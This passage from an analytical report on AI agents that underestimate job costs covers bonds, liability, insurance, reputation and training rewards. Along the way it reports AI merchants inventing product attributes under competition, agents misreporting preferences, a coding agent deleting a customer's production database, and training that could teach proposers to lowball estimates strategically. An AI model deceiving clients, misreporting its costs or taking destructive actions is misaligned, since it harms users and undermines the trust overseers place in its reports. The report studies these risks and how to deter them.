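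This is probably the closest existing thing to a test of lowballing, but Tang and colleagues deliberately held price equal by telling buyers that all tools cost the same and rejecting any description that mentioned cost. The test therefore doesn't show whether a seller that exaggerates what its tool does would also understate what a job will cost. One difference that could matter is that a buyer can see from the token bill at the end of the job that a quote was too low, but may never learn that a better tool was available.

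*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) studied AI merchants in a simulated marketplace. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented product attributes at rates of 63 to 80 percent, depending on the model, despite an instruction to be honest. Each merchant saw only some of its product's true attributes, and a wrong guess about the rest counted as an invention, so not all of these were lies. But the rate fell sharply when merchants lost sales for inventing attributes and a short note prompted them to reconsider. Ignorance alone would not explain that drop, which suggests that at least some of the conduct responds to incentives.

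Experiments on bidding give mixed evidence. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), AI buyers wrote a plan before bidding in an auction. When a plan stated an intention to shade, meaning to bid less than the item was worth to the buyer, the bid was below that value 97 percent of the time, so written plans can indicate intent. But GPT-4o seems to have been following a habit, because it stated this intention about as often when the winner paid its own bid, where shading makes sense, as when the winner paid the second-highest bid, where shading only risks losing the item.

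*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found agents more sensitive to the rules in systems that assign people to places, such as schools, based on ranked preferences. The agents misreported their preferences extensively when the rules rewarded it, and rules that make truth the best policy worked even better on them than on people. The two results are compatible because they come from different models and tasks, but they leave it unclear whether changing the payoffs would change a low quote.

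Low prices seem to win work. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average winning price, 0.55 on a normalised scale, and won 92.6 percent of its bids, while Qwen3-235B averaged 0.87 and won 47.1 percent. But the relationship was loose, since Llama 4 Maverick's winning price was about the same as Qwen's and it won only 18.6 percent. These figures also don't show what any bidder expected the work to cost.

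*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) separately tested the second step of lowballing, recovering the money after award. Once a seller had invested in the deal, AI buyers offered it at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to them. The buyers had the leverage, unlike in construction, but they plainly used it.

### Correcting estimates or deterring bidders

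None of these experiments combines a cost estimate, a rival and a record of what the bidder knew, but a fairly simple test could. A researcher would give a proposer the history of similar programming jobs, from which it could work out that the job needs about thirty worker runs. One copy would forecast the cost with nothing at stake, and another would write a plan in competition with rivals. If both estimated eighteen runs, the proposer would be making an error. If the first estimated thirty and the second eighteen, that would be good evidence of lowballing, particularly if the gap widened with more rivals. Repeating the test after training on winning plans would show whether competition creates the gap. The models in the forecasting studies have since been superseded. Among the Claude Sonnet models that Bai and colleagues tested, forecasts improved with each generation, so newer models may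 make fewer errors but have more scope to underestimate strategically.

The reason a proposer underestimates matters because a correction that works on an honest estimator can fail on a strategic one. Suppose a proposer regularly quotes eighteen runs for jobs that take thirty. An approver who knows this can correct the quotes by multiplying them by five-thirds. But a proposer that lowballs deliberately and learns about the multiplier can quote eleven, which the correction turns into about eighteen. The approver would then need a way to make low quotes unprofitable, through the proposer's stake or through what the approver can recover later.

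An honest proposer that quotes the true average cost will still overrun on many jobs, perhaps half, because token use varies so much between runs. A penalty for every overrun would punish it for ordinary variation, and its provider would probably respond by padding the estimates.

If AI proposers underestimate costs mostly by mistake, better information should help more. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), forecasts based on one trial run of a task had a correlation of 0.72 with actual cost, compared with 0.39 for forecasts that models made by introspection. Telling models about their past record helped less with cost. When Fradkin and Krishnan did this, the typical token forecast rose only from 19 to 25 percent of actual use, although forecasts of success improved a good deal.

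The approver needs to correct each bidder's forecast separately before choosing among them. Multiplying every forecast in the MarketBench table by the same number would leave Gemini looking cheaper than GPT-5.2-pro, but multiplying each model's forecast by its own past ratio of actual to forecast cost would reverse the order.

A tendency to underestimate that is left over from training is harder to classify. The proposer may not intend to mislead anyone on a given job, in which case threatening it with a penalty at that point would not deter it. Yet its estimates could keep falling as long as the developer trains on the plans that people choose. Correcting the estimates would help for a while. To stop the decline, the developer would have to reward estimates for matching the final bill, and it may need an incentive to do that if approvals bring in revenue.

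## Legal liability and bidder capital

Putting money at risk is one way to give a developer a reason to make its system's estimates match the final bill. Procurement does this through court-awarded damages or a bond that a guarantor must honour. Both work poorly on building firms with few assets, and an AI system has none, so the economics of nearly bankrupt contractors is a natural place to start.

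### Why bidders with little to lose bid low

In the earlier example, a job is equally likely to cost 60 or 140. A firm able to bear the whole loss bids 100, and a firm with assets of 10 bids 70. A firm with no assets breaks even at 60, because if the job costs 140 it closes and has nothing to hand over. The work would cost all three firms the same, but the poorest bids lowest because somebody else will bear the loss if the job costs 140.

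In the model that Calveras and colleagues built, a firm sets its bid so that its expected gain equals its expected loss. Let g be the cost in the cheap case, q the chance of the expensive case, and A the assets of a firm too poor to finish an expensive job. The firm gains b − g with probability 1 − q and loses A with probability q, so it breaks even when

b = g + qA / (1 − q)

With g = 60 and q = ½, the bid is 60 + A until A reaches 40, when the firm can finish the job whatever it costs. The formula does not include the expensive case's cost of 140, so the two poorer firms would bid the same if that cost were 200.

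The low bid saves the buyer nothing on average. The table applies the model's formulas to the example, ignoring interest. The last column shows what the buyer pays after seizing the bidder's assets and collecting any bond.

| Bidder's assets | Surety bond | Break-even bid | Buyer pays if the job costs 60 | Buyer pays if the job costs 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
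| 10 | None | 70 | 70 | 130 |
| 0 | None | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every row averages 100, but a default also means delay, litigation and a new tender, so the buyer does better with a sound firm at 100 than with a weak one at 60.

If the bidder has 40 of its own money to lose, its bid returns to 100. If a firm with no money instead buys a performance bond for 40 from a surety company, its bid rises only to 80. The surety expects to pay out half the time, so it charges a fee of 20, and the firm bids enough to cover the fee and the 60 the job costs in the cheap case. If the job costs 140, the firm has 60 left after the fee and is 80 short, and the surety would rather pay the 40 it promised than finish the work. A bond for 80 covers the whole shortfall, so the surety finishes the job, but its fee rises to 40 and the bid to 100.

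A letter of credit can weaken a sound firm, because the bank holds the assets the firm pledges. A firm with assets of 60 could normally absorb an overrun of 40. If the buyer demands a letter of credit for 40, the firm has only 20 left to work with and can no longer absorb the overrun.

More bidders make a weak winner more likely, because the auction picks a firm that may fail whenever at least one such firm bids. If one firm in five is that weak, the chance is 67 percent with five bidders and 89 percent with ten. Calveras and colleagues don't conclude that buyers should invite fewer bidders, because their model gives every firm the same costs, and in practice an extra bidder might be more efficient. They give the example of a 1996 auction in which the US government sold a block of radio frequencies for around $10 billion and let the winners pay later. Many bid more than they could afford,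 counting on renegotiation or bankruptcy, and several went bankrupt.

*Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement* (Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk, 2009) shows that a buyer has little room to design something better than an auction. The contractors in its model face the same uncertain cost and differ only in their assets, which the buyer cannot see. Whatever rule the buyer uses to pick the winner and set the price, a firm with fewer assets must be at least as likely to win as a richer one. A poorer firm can copy a richer firm's bid, and it gains more from winning at that price because it loses less if costs turn out high. It will therefore accept a lower price only if that wins it the job more often. At most, the buyer can avoid favouring poorer firms by posting one price and choosing at random among the firms that accept it.

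Burguet and colleagues also find that an auction can be the wrong choice even if a default costs the buyer nothing extra. A financially weak firm profits because the buyer can't see its finances, and this profit grows with the chance that the firm will default. Stronger price competition raises that chance, so the buyer can end up paying more overall.

These results depend on the buyer not knowing which bidders are financially weak. A surety checks for weakness by asking for audited accounts, a list of completed jobs and letters of recommendation, and it charges weaker firms more. Congress first provided for surety bonds in 1894, after it emerged that most contractors who went bankrupt during a public project had been close to bankruptcy before they won it.

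Calveras and colleagues think bonds work but that American bonds are often too large. A performance bond on a federal construction project usually covers 100 percent of the contract price. In their model, the best size depends on how uncertain the cost is, how many firms bid, how solvent the industry is, what a default would cost and the interest rate, but not on the expected cost of the job. Suppose tying up money behind a bond costs 5 percent of the bond's size. For a routine job that will cost either 95 or 105, a bond of 10 removes all the risk, and firms bid 100.50. A bond equal to the contract price raises the bid to about 105.26 and adds no protection. Calveras and colleagues suggest smaller bonds for familiar work, such as a local road, than for a project like the Channel Tunnel.

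Some field evidence indicates that bonds help. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, studied US federal procurement from 2005 to 2015, using variation in the threshold above which construction contracts need a bond. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5 percent and extra costs by 3.7 percent. Net of premiums, which the contract price includes, this saved about 4 percent of the budget for federal construction projects and 16 percent for mid-size ones. The figures don't separate low bidding from other causes of delay and overrun. They also offer suggestive evidence that the gains come from sureties selecting and monitoring contractors. If so, a good part of a bond's value depends on the surety's diligence rather than on the bidder's fear of loss.

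### An AI system as the bidder with no assets

An AI plan proposer only partly resembles the firm with A = 0, which bids 60. The formula describes a bidder that wants a profit, knows that the job may cost 140, and ignores that possibility because somebody else will pay for it. The models in the forecasting experiments underestimated their token use even though they had nothing to gain from a low estimate, and a requirement to hold capital would not correct that.

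An AI system may face the same payoffs as a penniless firm even if it doesn't reason like one. Training on approved plans, without the final bill, rewards a low estimate whether the job turns out cheap or expensive. The system could therefore learn to bid like a penniless firm without calculating who pays. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, a deposit in the system's name might have no effect, because losing the deposit would change the estimates only if the loss also fed back into the training.

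A proposer that bills by the token has even less reason to avoid lowballing than a contractor with no assets. Under a fixed price, that contractor gains nothing by bidding below 60, because it could not finish the job even in the cheap case. The metered proposer has no such floor and loses no more by quoting 30 than by quoting 60.

A performance bond would also help little here. It pays when a contractor fails to finish, but the approver's typical complaint is that the work was finished and cost too much. For the same reason, the bond doesn't cover a contractor who recovers a low bid through change orders. Calveras and colleagues deliberately leave such contractors out of their analysis.

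The theory probably fits some providers better than any AI system. *AI Agents are not ready* (a preprint) distinguishes the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it and the developer that builds an agent on top. A small developer might sell finished work at a fixed price and pay a larger company for the tokens. If it has little money of its own, it is in the weak contractor's position, because it can quote as if jobs will be cheap and close if too many turn out expensive. A buyer would have good reason to look at that developer's accounts. A large provider that sells metered tokens has plenty of money, but it is difficult to establish that it owes any of it.

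### Who answers for a low estimate today

Under American law, an AI system cannot owe money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law on acting for others, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that this is because a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or take on obligations. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit adds in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. It expects courts to use agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes to decide which person or company is responsible.

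The Restatement's rule is awkward for an approver who has been given a low estimate. If the proposer is the approver's own instrument, nobody has made a bid. The approver is more like a builder whose estimating software got the figure wrong than a buyer misled by a contractor, and can complain only to the software's supplier.

A 2026 appeal decision points the same way. Amazon had obtained an order that stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for users. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the agent's help. The decision doesn't settle anything about estimates, because it concerns a computer-hacking statute and relied on the fact that this agent works through the browser on the user's own machine. The judges left open what happens when a provider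 has more control, and Wu notes that agents are increasingly moving to providers' servers.

Wu would rather have courts decide on whose behalf the agent was acting. He argues that the provider, not the code, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. Wu does not discuss cost estimates, but a court that adopted his test could consider whether a low estimate served the user's task or the provider's interest in selling more tokens.

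A provider might not escape liability by blaming its system's autonomy. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Lowballing depends on what the bidder knew, and a court might find sufficient proof of that if a provider had records of similar jobs taking thirty worker runs but kept showing users a figure of eighteen.

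Kolt looks to the Restatement for rules that lawmakers could adapt to the companies behind AI agents. Its rule on careless selection and supervision covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits unpredictable systems. The limit would seldom prevent liability for cost overruns, since a provider that warns users about overruns has plainly foreseen them. The Restatement also holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care. Applied to AI, that standard could expose the maker of a dedicated cost estimator to more liability than the maker of a general assistant, and Kolt worries that it would push well-resourced developers away from specialised agents. Approvers could then have fewer good estimators.

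Legislation has not filled the gap. Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance*, a trade-press overview, reports that no country had a comprehensive statute on AI agents as of 2026. Kolt cites provisions of the EU's AI Act on record-keeping by some providers and on human oversight in some settings. Such records could help an approver prove a claim, but they don't make an estimate binding.

That leaves the contract, which probably matters most in practice. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A token overrun is itself a fee, so if the job falls within the twelve months, the cap is at least as large as the overrun. The cap is more likely to limit a claim for the consequences of a bad plan, such as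 a missed deadline or lost data. After a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database, the company's chief executive promised a refund, but only as goodwill.

The bigger obstacle for an approver is that a low estimate usually doesn't breach the contract. A provider that calls its figure a floor is effectively not promising to stay near it. Terms differ in how far they disclaim a system's output, and providers revise them, so a customer has to check the current contract. To make the provider pay, the contract must define when an estimate counts as wrong, as the refund above one and a half times the estimate does. Even then, the clause helps only if the provider has the money to pay.

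### Escrow and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment scheme called the Agentic Risk Standard and compares it with performance bonds in construction. The user and the provider sign an agreement that states the task, payment, deadlines and how to judge the result. If the user risks only the fee, as when an agent writes a report, an escrow account holds the fee until the work passes. If the agent handles the user's money, as in trading, escrow is not enough, because the money is exposed before anyone can judge the outcome. An underwriter then prices the risk, may require collateral from the provider, and promises to reimburse the user for specified failures.

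The incentives apply to the provider, which can lose its fee or its collateral. Like a surety, the underwriter also has reason to examine providers and charge the risky ones more.

A wrong estimate alone would not trigger a payment. The scheme covers failures such as non-delivery, bad execution and departure from what the user intended, and a job quoted at 70 that cost 100 could involve none of them. The escrow could still discourage lowballing through the amount it holds. If the agreement fixes the fee at 70, it becomes a fixed-price contract and the provider has to absorb the other 30, so quoting low is no longer profitable.

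The user would then be safe from the overrun but could still end up without the work. If the provider has spent 40 when it finds that the job needs another 100, finishing would bring in only 70, so it does better to stop. The user gets the fee back but has an unfinished job, which a surety with a large enough bond would have completed. The provider also has to set a fee in advance, which is hard when one run of a task can cost several times as much as another.

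The evidence for the scheme itself is a simulation in which users, providers and underwriters interact under different prices and contract terms. The simulation can't show whether underwriters could price the risk of real agents. The escrow for fee-only jobs follows existing practice in agent marketplaces. The specification is open source, and two of the authors work at t54.ai, whose repository hosts it.

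### Reserves that the provider forfeits

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues propose verifiable agent insurance, in which a provider pays when a user proves that its agent broke a rule. The provider registers the rule on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter, along with a fixed payout and a reserve of money. Software must be able to check the rule, for example that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. While the agent works, the provider's software logs its actions and sends the user signed fingerprints of the log, so that later tampering can be detected. A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which the provider keeps if the claim fails. The provider loses if it doesn't give the log to an independent verifier within three days.

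Here too, the money at risk is the provider's. The design assumes that the agent may break rules and alter any records it can reach, so it does not rely on the threat of loss to deter the agent.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues implemented five kinds of rule, and none covers a wrong estimate. The closest one limits the number of actions, the total amount or repeated calls. A provider could use it to promise that no job will exceed twenty-seven worker runs, but a plan that quoted three runs and took twenty-six would still pass. A better rule would pay out when a job's run count exceeds one and a half times the estimate in the log. Providers can add rules to the scheme, so this looks feasible if the agent records its estimate in a form that software can read.

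In their tests across three sets of agent tasks, the scheme detected a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8 percent when the agents recorded permissions and security-relevant actions as structured data instead of leaving them in conversation. The false alarm rate was about 7 percent in both cases. Detection of overruns might well be better, because counting worker runs is simpler than working out whether a user authorised an action.

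Some features work better for harmful acts than for estimates. Because the payout is fixed, a provider that went one run over the limit would owe as much as one that went a hundred over, so it would have no reason to economise once past the limit. Users can also collect for violations they provoke. This is sensible for a rule about whom the agent may email, since an agent ought to resist trickery, but an approver could provoke an overrun just by asking for more work.

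The reserve also works as a cap on liability. In the paper's example, a provider deposits 1 ETH (a unit of cryptocurrency) and promises 0.1 ETH per violation. Ten successful claims would empty the reserve, and later claimants would have to wait until the provider topped it up. A provider initially has to deposit only enough for one payout. If users could recover nothing beyond the reserve, a provider with a small one would be much like the contractor with assets of 10. A large reserve ties up working capital, as a letter of credit does.

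Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues put 16 claims from 13 sessions through the system on a public blockchain to check that it settles claims correctly. They ran these tests themselves, so the results don't show whether customers would notice violations or file claims.

### Assets held for the agent

Another approach gives the agent its own fund, which it can lose. Legal writers sometimes call this a digital peculium. In Roman law, a peculium was property that a master let a slave manage, and it often limited the master's liability for the slave's dealings. The registered capital that Leibo and colleagues propose would be such a fund, and they add that a court could "arrest" the system's core software, as it arrests a ship. They have in mind long-running agents with a memory and a registered or cryptographic address, whereas a model that writes one plan and stops would have no fund to seize.

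The effect depends on whose money is in the fund. A provider that has to fill the fund and refill it after each loss has a reason to improve the estimates. But if the law caps the provider's liability at the fund, the arrangement is a new form of limited liability. A company with billions could put 10 behind each agent and quote 70 for the job that costs 60 or 140, just as the weak contractor does. A small fund is better than nothing for the ownerless agents that mainly concern Leibo and colleagues, but for a commercial proposer with a known provider, it could leave the approver worse off than an ordinary claim against the company.

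Before seizing anything, a court would also have to decide that a low estimate gives the approver a claim, so the contract would still need a clause even with a fund. Arresting ships is an established practice, but extending it to AI systems is only a proposal.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents stake their reputation as collateral because they have no assets. A blockchain would hold a score based on each agent's past work, including whether it finished on time, and a default would lower the score. The lower score would not compensate anyone for the default. Xu also describes machines as having no motivation of their own, so the penalty would have to work through an owner who wants more business or through buyers who check the score, which makes it a form of repeated dealing rather than capital.

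### The jobs that money at risk can still do

Compensation is the easiest of the four jobs to carry over to AI plan proposers. It requires a provider or guarantor that can pay and a clause that fixes how far the bill may exceed the estimate. It works whether the low figure was a mistake or a lowball. It may be worth little for small tasks, because few people will post a bond and file a claim over a few dollars of tokens.

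Screening carries over from construction bonds to AI plan proposers if a guarantor with its own money at stake can see how a provider's earlier jobs turned out. The guarantor could charge more to cover a provider whose jobs regularly run over, or refuse to cover it, which would protect a first-time approver who has no records. Field evidence on construction bonds makes screening the most promising of a bond's functions, although neither of the two schemes that would use a guarantor or a reserve has been tried on cost estimates.

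Deterrence has to target the provider, and it works only if the provider bears some of the cost overrun. Under plain metering, the provider bears none of it. Deposits and fines don't give the AI system itself a reason to quote honestly when it writes the plan, though a developer could use the losses as a training signal for later estimates.

The approver learns little from a provider having money at risk. A high premium may suggest that the provider's estimates are unreliable, but it doesn't show how much the proposed work is likely to cost.

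## Repeated dealings and reputation

A contractor with nothing for a court to seize may still quote honestly if it wants the buyer's next job. The value of that future work is V in the condition for lowballing, and the threat of losing it can deter a low quote without a lawsuit or a deposit. With a plan proposer, the future work usually goes to the provider, but a record of the proposer's past estimates can help an approver even if nobody would lose anything because of it.

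### What the next job is worth

Economists call an agreement a relational contract if it holds because both sides want to keep dealing with each other, whether or not a court would enforce it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the prospect of repeat sales keeps a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces any promise and that a cheated customer tells every other customer. A seller who cheats then makes an extra profit once but loses its later sales, so it does better by staying honest if the profit on those sales, discounted to the present, exceeds the one-time gain.

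Suppose a contractor earns a profit of 5 on each job and values each later job at 0.9 of the one before, because of delay and the chance that no more work comes. With this discount factor, its future work is worth 5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), or 45. Suppose it could gain 20 by lowballing, as in the earlier example. If buyers always catch lowballing, the contractor loses future work worth 45 to gain 20, so it does better to quote honestly. Lowballing is more profitable if buyers catch it less than 44 percent of the time, or if they always catch it but the discount factor is below 0.8, perhaps because the buyer rarely has work to offer.

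This depends on the profit of 5. Klein and Leffler's main result is that a seller whose price only just covers its costs will always cheat, even if every customer hears about it, because it earns nothing on the later sales it would lose. Buyers have to pay somewhat more than cost to deter cheating. This is a problem for an approver who always picks the cheapest plan, because that habit removes the profit the winner would otherwise risk losing by cheating.

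A seller that intends to cheat will sell as much as it can first. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5 percent, some price premium will deter cheating unless the cheat can increase its output by more than about twenty times. A builder couldn't expand that much, but a provider can run many copies of a proposer at once. In the example, three low quotes before the first bill arrives would gain it 60, more than the 45 at stake.

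A buyer's promises also depend on repeated dealings to be credible. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that when no court can enforce a bonus, the future value of the relationship limits how large a bonus the buyer can credibly promise. A company that uses a coding agent every day could promise its provider a bonus whenever the bill matches the estimate. A buyer with a single job could make the same promise, but the provider would have little reason to believe it.

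### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a firm that has lost its customers cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. The example depends on that assumption. If a new identity costs 3 and buyers treat it like the old one, losing its customers costs a firm only about 3, which is too little to deter it from taking a gain of 20. Buyers could make starting again more expensive by offering newcomers less work or lower pay. A newcomer that earned nothing on its first five jobs would forgo about 18, which together with the fee of 3 is just enough to deter. But honest newcomers would also have to do those five jobs for nothing, and some would choose not to enter.

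Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller that can abandon its identity. Its reputation consists of a score and the depth of the track record behind that score, and an increase in either brings more business. In each period the seller either works honestly or steals a share of the money it handles. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business customers entrust to it and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later scores. If it steals, its reputation falls and it may have to pay to re-enter the market. They assume that the seller maximises its lifetime profit, that misconduct always damages its reputation, and that feedback involves neither luck nor fake reviews.

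Reputation is always valuable in this model, but more of it doesn't always make the agent more honest. A better reputation raises the fees that the agent can expect and also the sum that it could take. If reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever

θ > f / (1 − β)

Here θ is the share of one period's business that the agent could take, f is its fee as a share of that business, and β is the discount factor. Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06 in most of their calculations. With β = 0.9, the stream of fees is worth 0.6 of a period's business, less than the 0.7 the agent could take, so its temptation grows as customers trust it with more. With β = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 and the temptation shrinks instead.

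Their simulations also compared an agent that had to start over with one that kept its name and a damaged score. Cheating was generally profitable in more situations for the agent that kept its name, because part of its track record survived. A lasting identity is therefore of little use if buyers keep giving work to agents with bad records. Deposits usually reduced cheating, but they also made honest agents spend less on quality.

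The model describes theft, so it has to be adapted before it can be applied to estimates. A provider whose metered job overruns keeps only the margin on the extra tokens, so θ is probably much smaller and reputation is more likely to discipline the provider. But customers notice theft, whereas an overrun can have innocent explanations, so the model is too generous in assuming that misconduct always damages the agent's reputation. It also assumes that the agent maximises profit, which fits a company, or a swindler running a fleet of agents, better than it fits a language model.

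### Attempts to make identity last

Agents are hardest to identify where anyone can launch one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an agent without a verifiable identity can defect and then reappear as a different agent. It cites security researchers who could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people.

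ERC-8004, a standard first used on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives each agent a public identifier to which clients can attach ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 agents registered on three blockchains up to May. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 percent had a valid registration file and a working service address. Most ratings were not tied to a real transaction, and making or ruining a reputation cost a median of about five cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers on each blockchain as likely to be one party posing as many. The identifiers are also transferable, so an operator could presumably sell a well-rated one to somebody who intends to exploit its reputation.

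Payment records are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by the chains of payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. The paper tests this method with simulated attackers on 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. Manipulating the provider ratings for 813 buyers cost attackers 20 percent of what those buyers spent, which made it about 23 times as hard as under the usual method of recommending whatever similar buyers chose. Starting again under a new identity would also be more expensive, because the provider would have to attract real money before it earned a rating. But a payment shows only that somebody paid, so a provider that regularly bills 100 for jobs quoted at 70 would look well established.

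Other proposals tie the identity to something harder to replace. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) combines fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour with a cryptographic identity and delegated liability. Leibo and colleagues describe one design that gives every agent a non-transferable identifier, linked to its human operator if it has one, and might put new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation. Their second design defines an agent by its place among supervisors, peers and predecessors, so a new agent inherits its creator's reputation. An operator then gains less by copying an agent with a bad reputation, because the copy has the same ancestry.

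The most basic difficulty is that agents can be copied. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that people can prove they are distinct individuals by their bodies or social ties, while anyone can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost. Even with perfect identifiers, it would be unclear what a record should attach to. Suppose one of a thousand copies of a model lowballs. If the bad record belongs to that copy, the provider can retire it and start another. If the record belongs to the model, the provider can release a new version and truthfully say that the old one is gone.

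This suggests keeping one record for the provider and another for each version. Threats work best against the provider, whose customers, company name and bank account persist from one version to the next. The version's record is best for predictions, because a particular version produced the estimates and a provider with a clean history can still release one that estimates badly.

### A record that predicts without threatening

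A record of what a model version estimated and what its jobs cost can help predict how far off its next estimate will be, even if the record doesn't influence the model's behavior. Because all copies of a version share the same tendencies, one user's jobs are evidence about the next user's. A builder might need a decade to complete 25 comparable projects, while a popular coding agent could complete that many in minutes.

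Suppose a version's last 25 jobs cost on average 1.4 times their estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is then 0.1, so the true average ratio is probably between 1.2 and 1.6. For jobs quoted at 70, the average bill should be about 98 and is probably between 84 and 112, though the bill for a single job could fall well outside that range.

Such a record becomes less useful the more the proposer has changed since the recorded jobs. An approver who applied an old ratio of 1.4 to a newer, accurate version would raise its estimate of 100 to 140, and might choose a worse proposer. The prompt matters too, as Bai and colleagues' tests with and without a worked example showed, and a provider can change its prompts at any time without renaming the product.

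An overrun ratio learned from small bug fixes may be far too low for moving a large program to a new language, because token use grows faster than the number of rounds. Conditions can also change after the ratio is learned. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that its operator tested when few other agents were competing for slots, and that faces dozens six months later. The approver's habits can change the ratio too. An approver who used to take the only plan on offer and now picks the lowest of five will see larger overruns from the same proposer, because of the winner's curse.

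Reid and colleagues recommend recalibrating evaluations regularly and measuring an agent's drift against an internal baseline. For estimates, that would mean recording the version, prompt, kind of task and date with each result, and giving less weight to a result when any of these has changed. This quickly reduces the usable evidence. If the 25 jobs split evenly among five kinds of task, the standard error for each kind rises from 0.1 to 0.22, and the range around a ratio of 1.4 widens to roughly 0.95 to 1.85. An approver with few jobs of its own would need to pool records with other users or get them from the provider, which has an interest in making them look good.

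### Where the next job still counts

Providers are the clearest case of a party with future work to protect. Suppose a customer is worth 45 to a provider, as in the example, and a low estimate brings in an extra margin of 2 on the overrun. Lowballing then loses the provider money if it drives away more than about 4 percent of the customers who experience it. That threshold is low compared with construction, where the gain was 20. Most providers can estimate the figure from their own billing data, but an outsider would find it hard to check.

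The deterrent is weaker if customers have nowhere better to go. Models from several providers underestimate their token use, so a customer who left one provider over a low estimate might get another low estimate from the next. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, the damage from a bad one falls on the whole industry. Similarly, a user who concludes that coding agents in general overrun their estimates will punish accurate providers along with the others. Some users deal only with a small developer, which can close and reopen under a new name.

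A provider that wants to keep its customers still has to change the system's estimates, mainly through training. Training is thus a counterpart of repeated dealing. A builder that loses work after a low bid may quote more carefully next time. A model version does not learn from losing its provider a customer, but its successor can if the developer includes the loss in the training signal. The developer's choice of signal therefore matters a great deal.

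Suppose a proposer's estimates for jobs that cost 100 vary between 80, 90 and 100, and approvers accept 60, 50 and 40 percent of these plans respectively. Training that rewards approval will make the estimate of 80 more common, because approvers accept it most often. Training that rewards closeness to the final bill will make the estimate of 100 more common. The two rewards conflict when estimates are below cost. Above cost, both favor lower estimates, because approvers dislike a quote of 120 and it is also inaccurate.

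A developer could give a reward of 1 for approval and subtract a penalty for each unit by which the bill exceeds the estimate. Only approved plans can incur the penalty, because a rejected plan never produces a bill.

| Estimate | Chance of approval | Average reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.01 per unit | Penalty of 0.03 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 90 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
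| 100 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the small penalty, the estimate of 80 still earns the most, so training would keep lowering the estimates, but more slowly. With the larger penalty, the honest estimate earns the most. Keeping approval in the mixture also discourages padding. If approvers accepted 30 percent of plans quoted at 110, those plans would earn only 0.30.

Neither signal depends on the model having a preference for future work. The developer has to link each bill to its plan, because approval data alone, like the auction memory that Alazraki and colleagues built, don't include the final cost. A proposer that also executes its plans could learn to meet the estimate by doing less of the work, so the developer would also have to check the quality of the result. The penalty has to be high enough that the developer loses some approvals, and the developer's main commercial reason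 to set it that high is to avoid losing customers.

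## Checking the cost after the work is done

Training a proposer to make estimates that match the final bill, or making its provider pay when the bill exceeds the estimate, works only if somebody can measure the cost and trust the figure. Buyers of ships and bridges pay auditors to do this, which is called ex post cost verification. Metering could make verification cheaper for AI plans, but the party that sends the bill also runs the meter, so its figures may be hard to trust.

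### Facts, judgments and defective pricing

A defence department negotiating with the only maker of a part has no competing bids to compare. Chapter 271 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, formerly the Truth in Negotiations Act, therefore requires such a supplier to hand over its cost data before the price is settled. The supplier must certify that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the data are accurate, complete and current. The same duty applies when a contractor prices a large change to an existing contract.

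According to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), the duty to submit certified cost or pricing data starts at $10 million for contracts entered into after 30 June 2026. Older contracts, and generally changes to them, keep the previous threshold of $2.5 million. If the data are defective, the government can cut the price and charge interest, and the contractor may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises false demands for government money.

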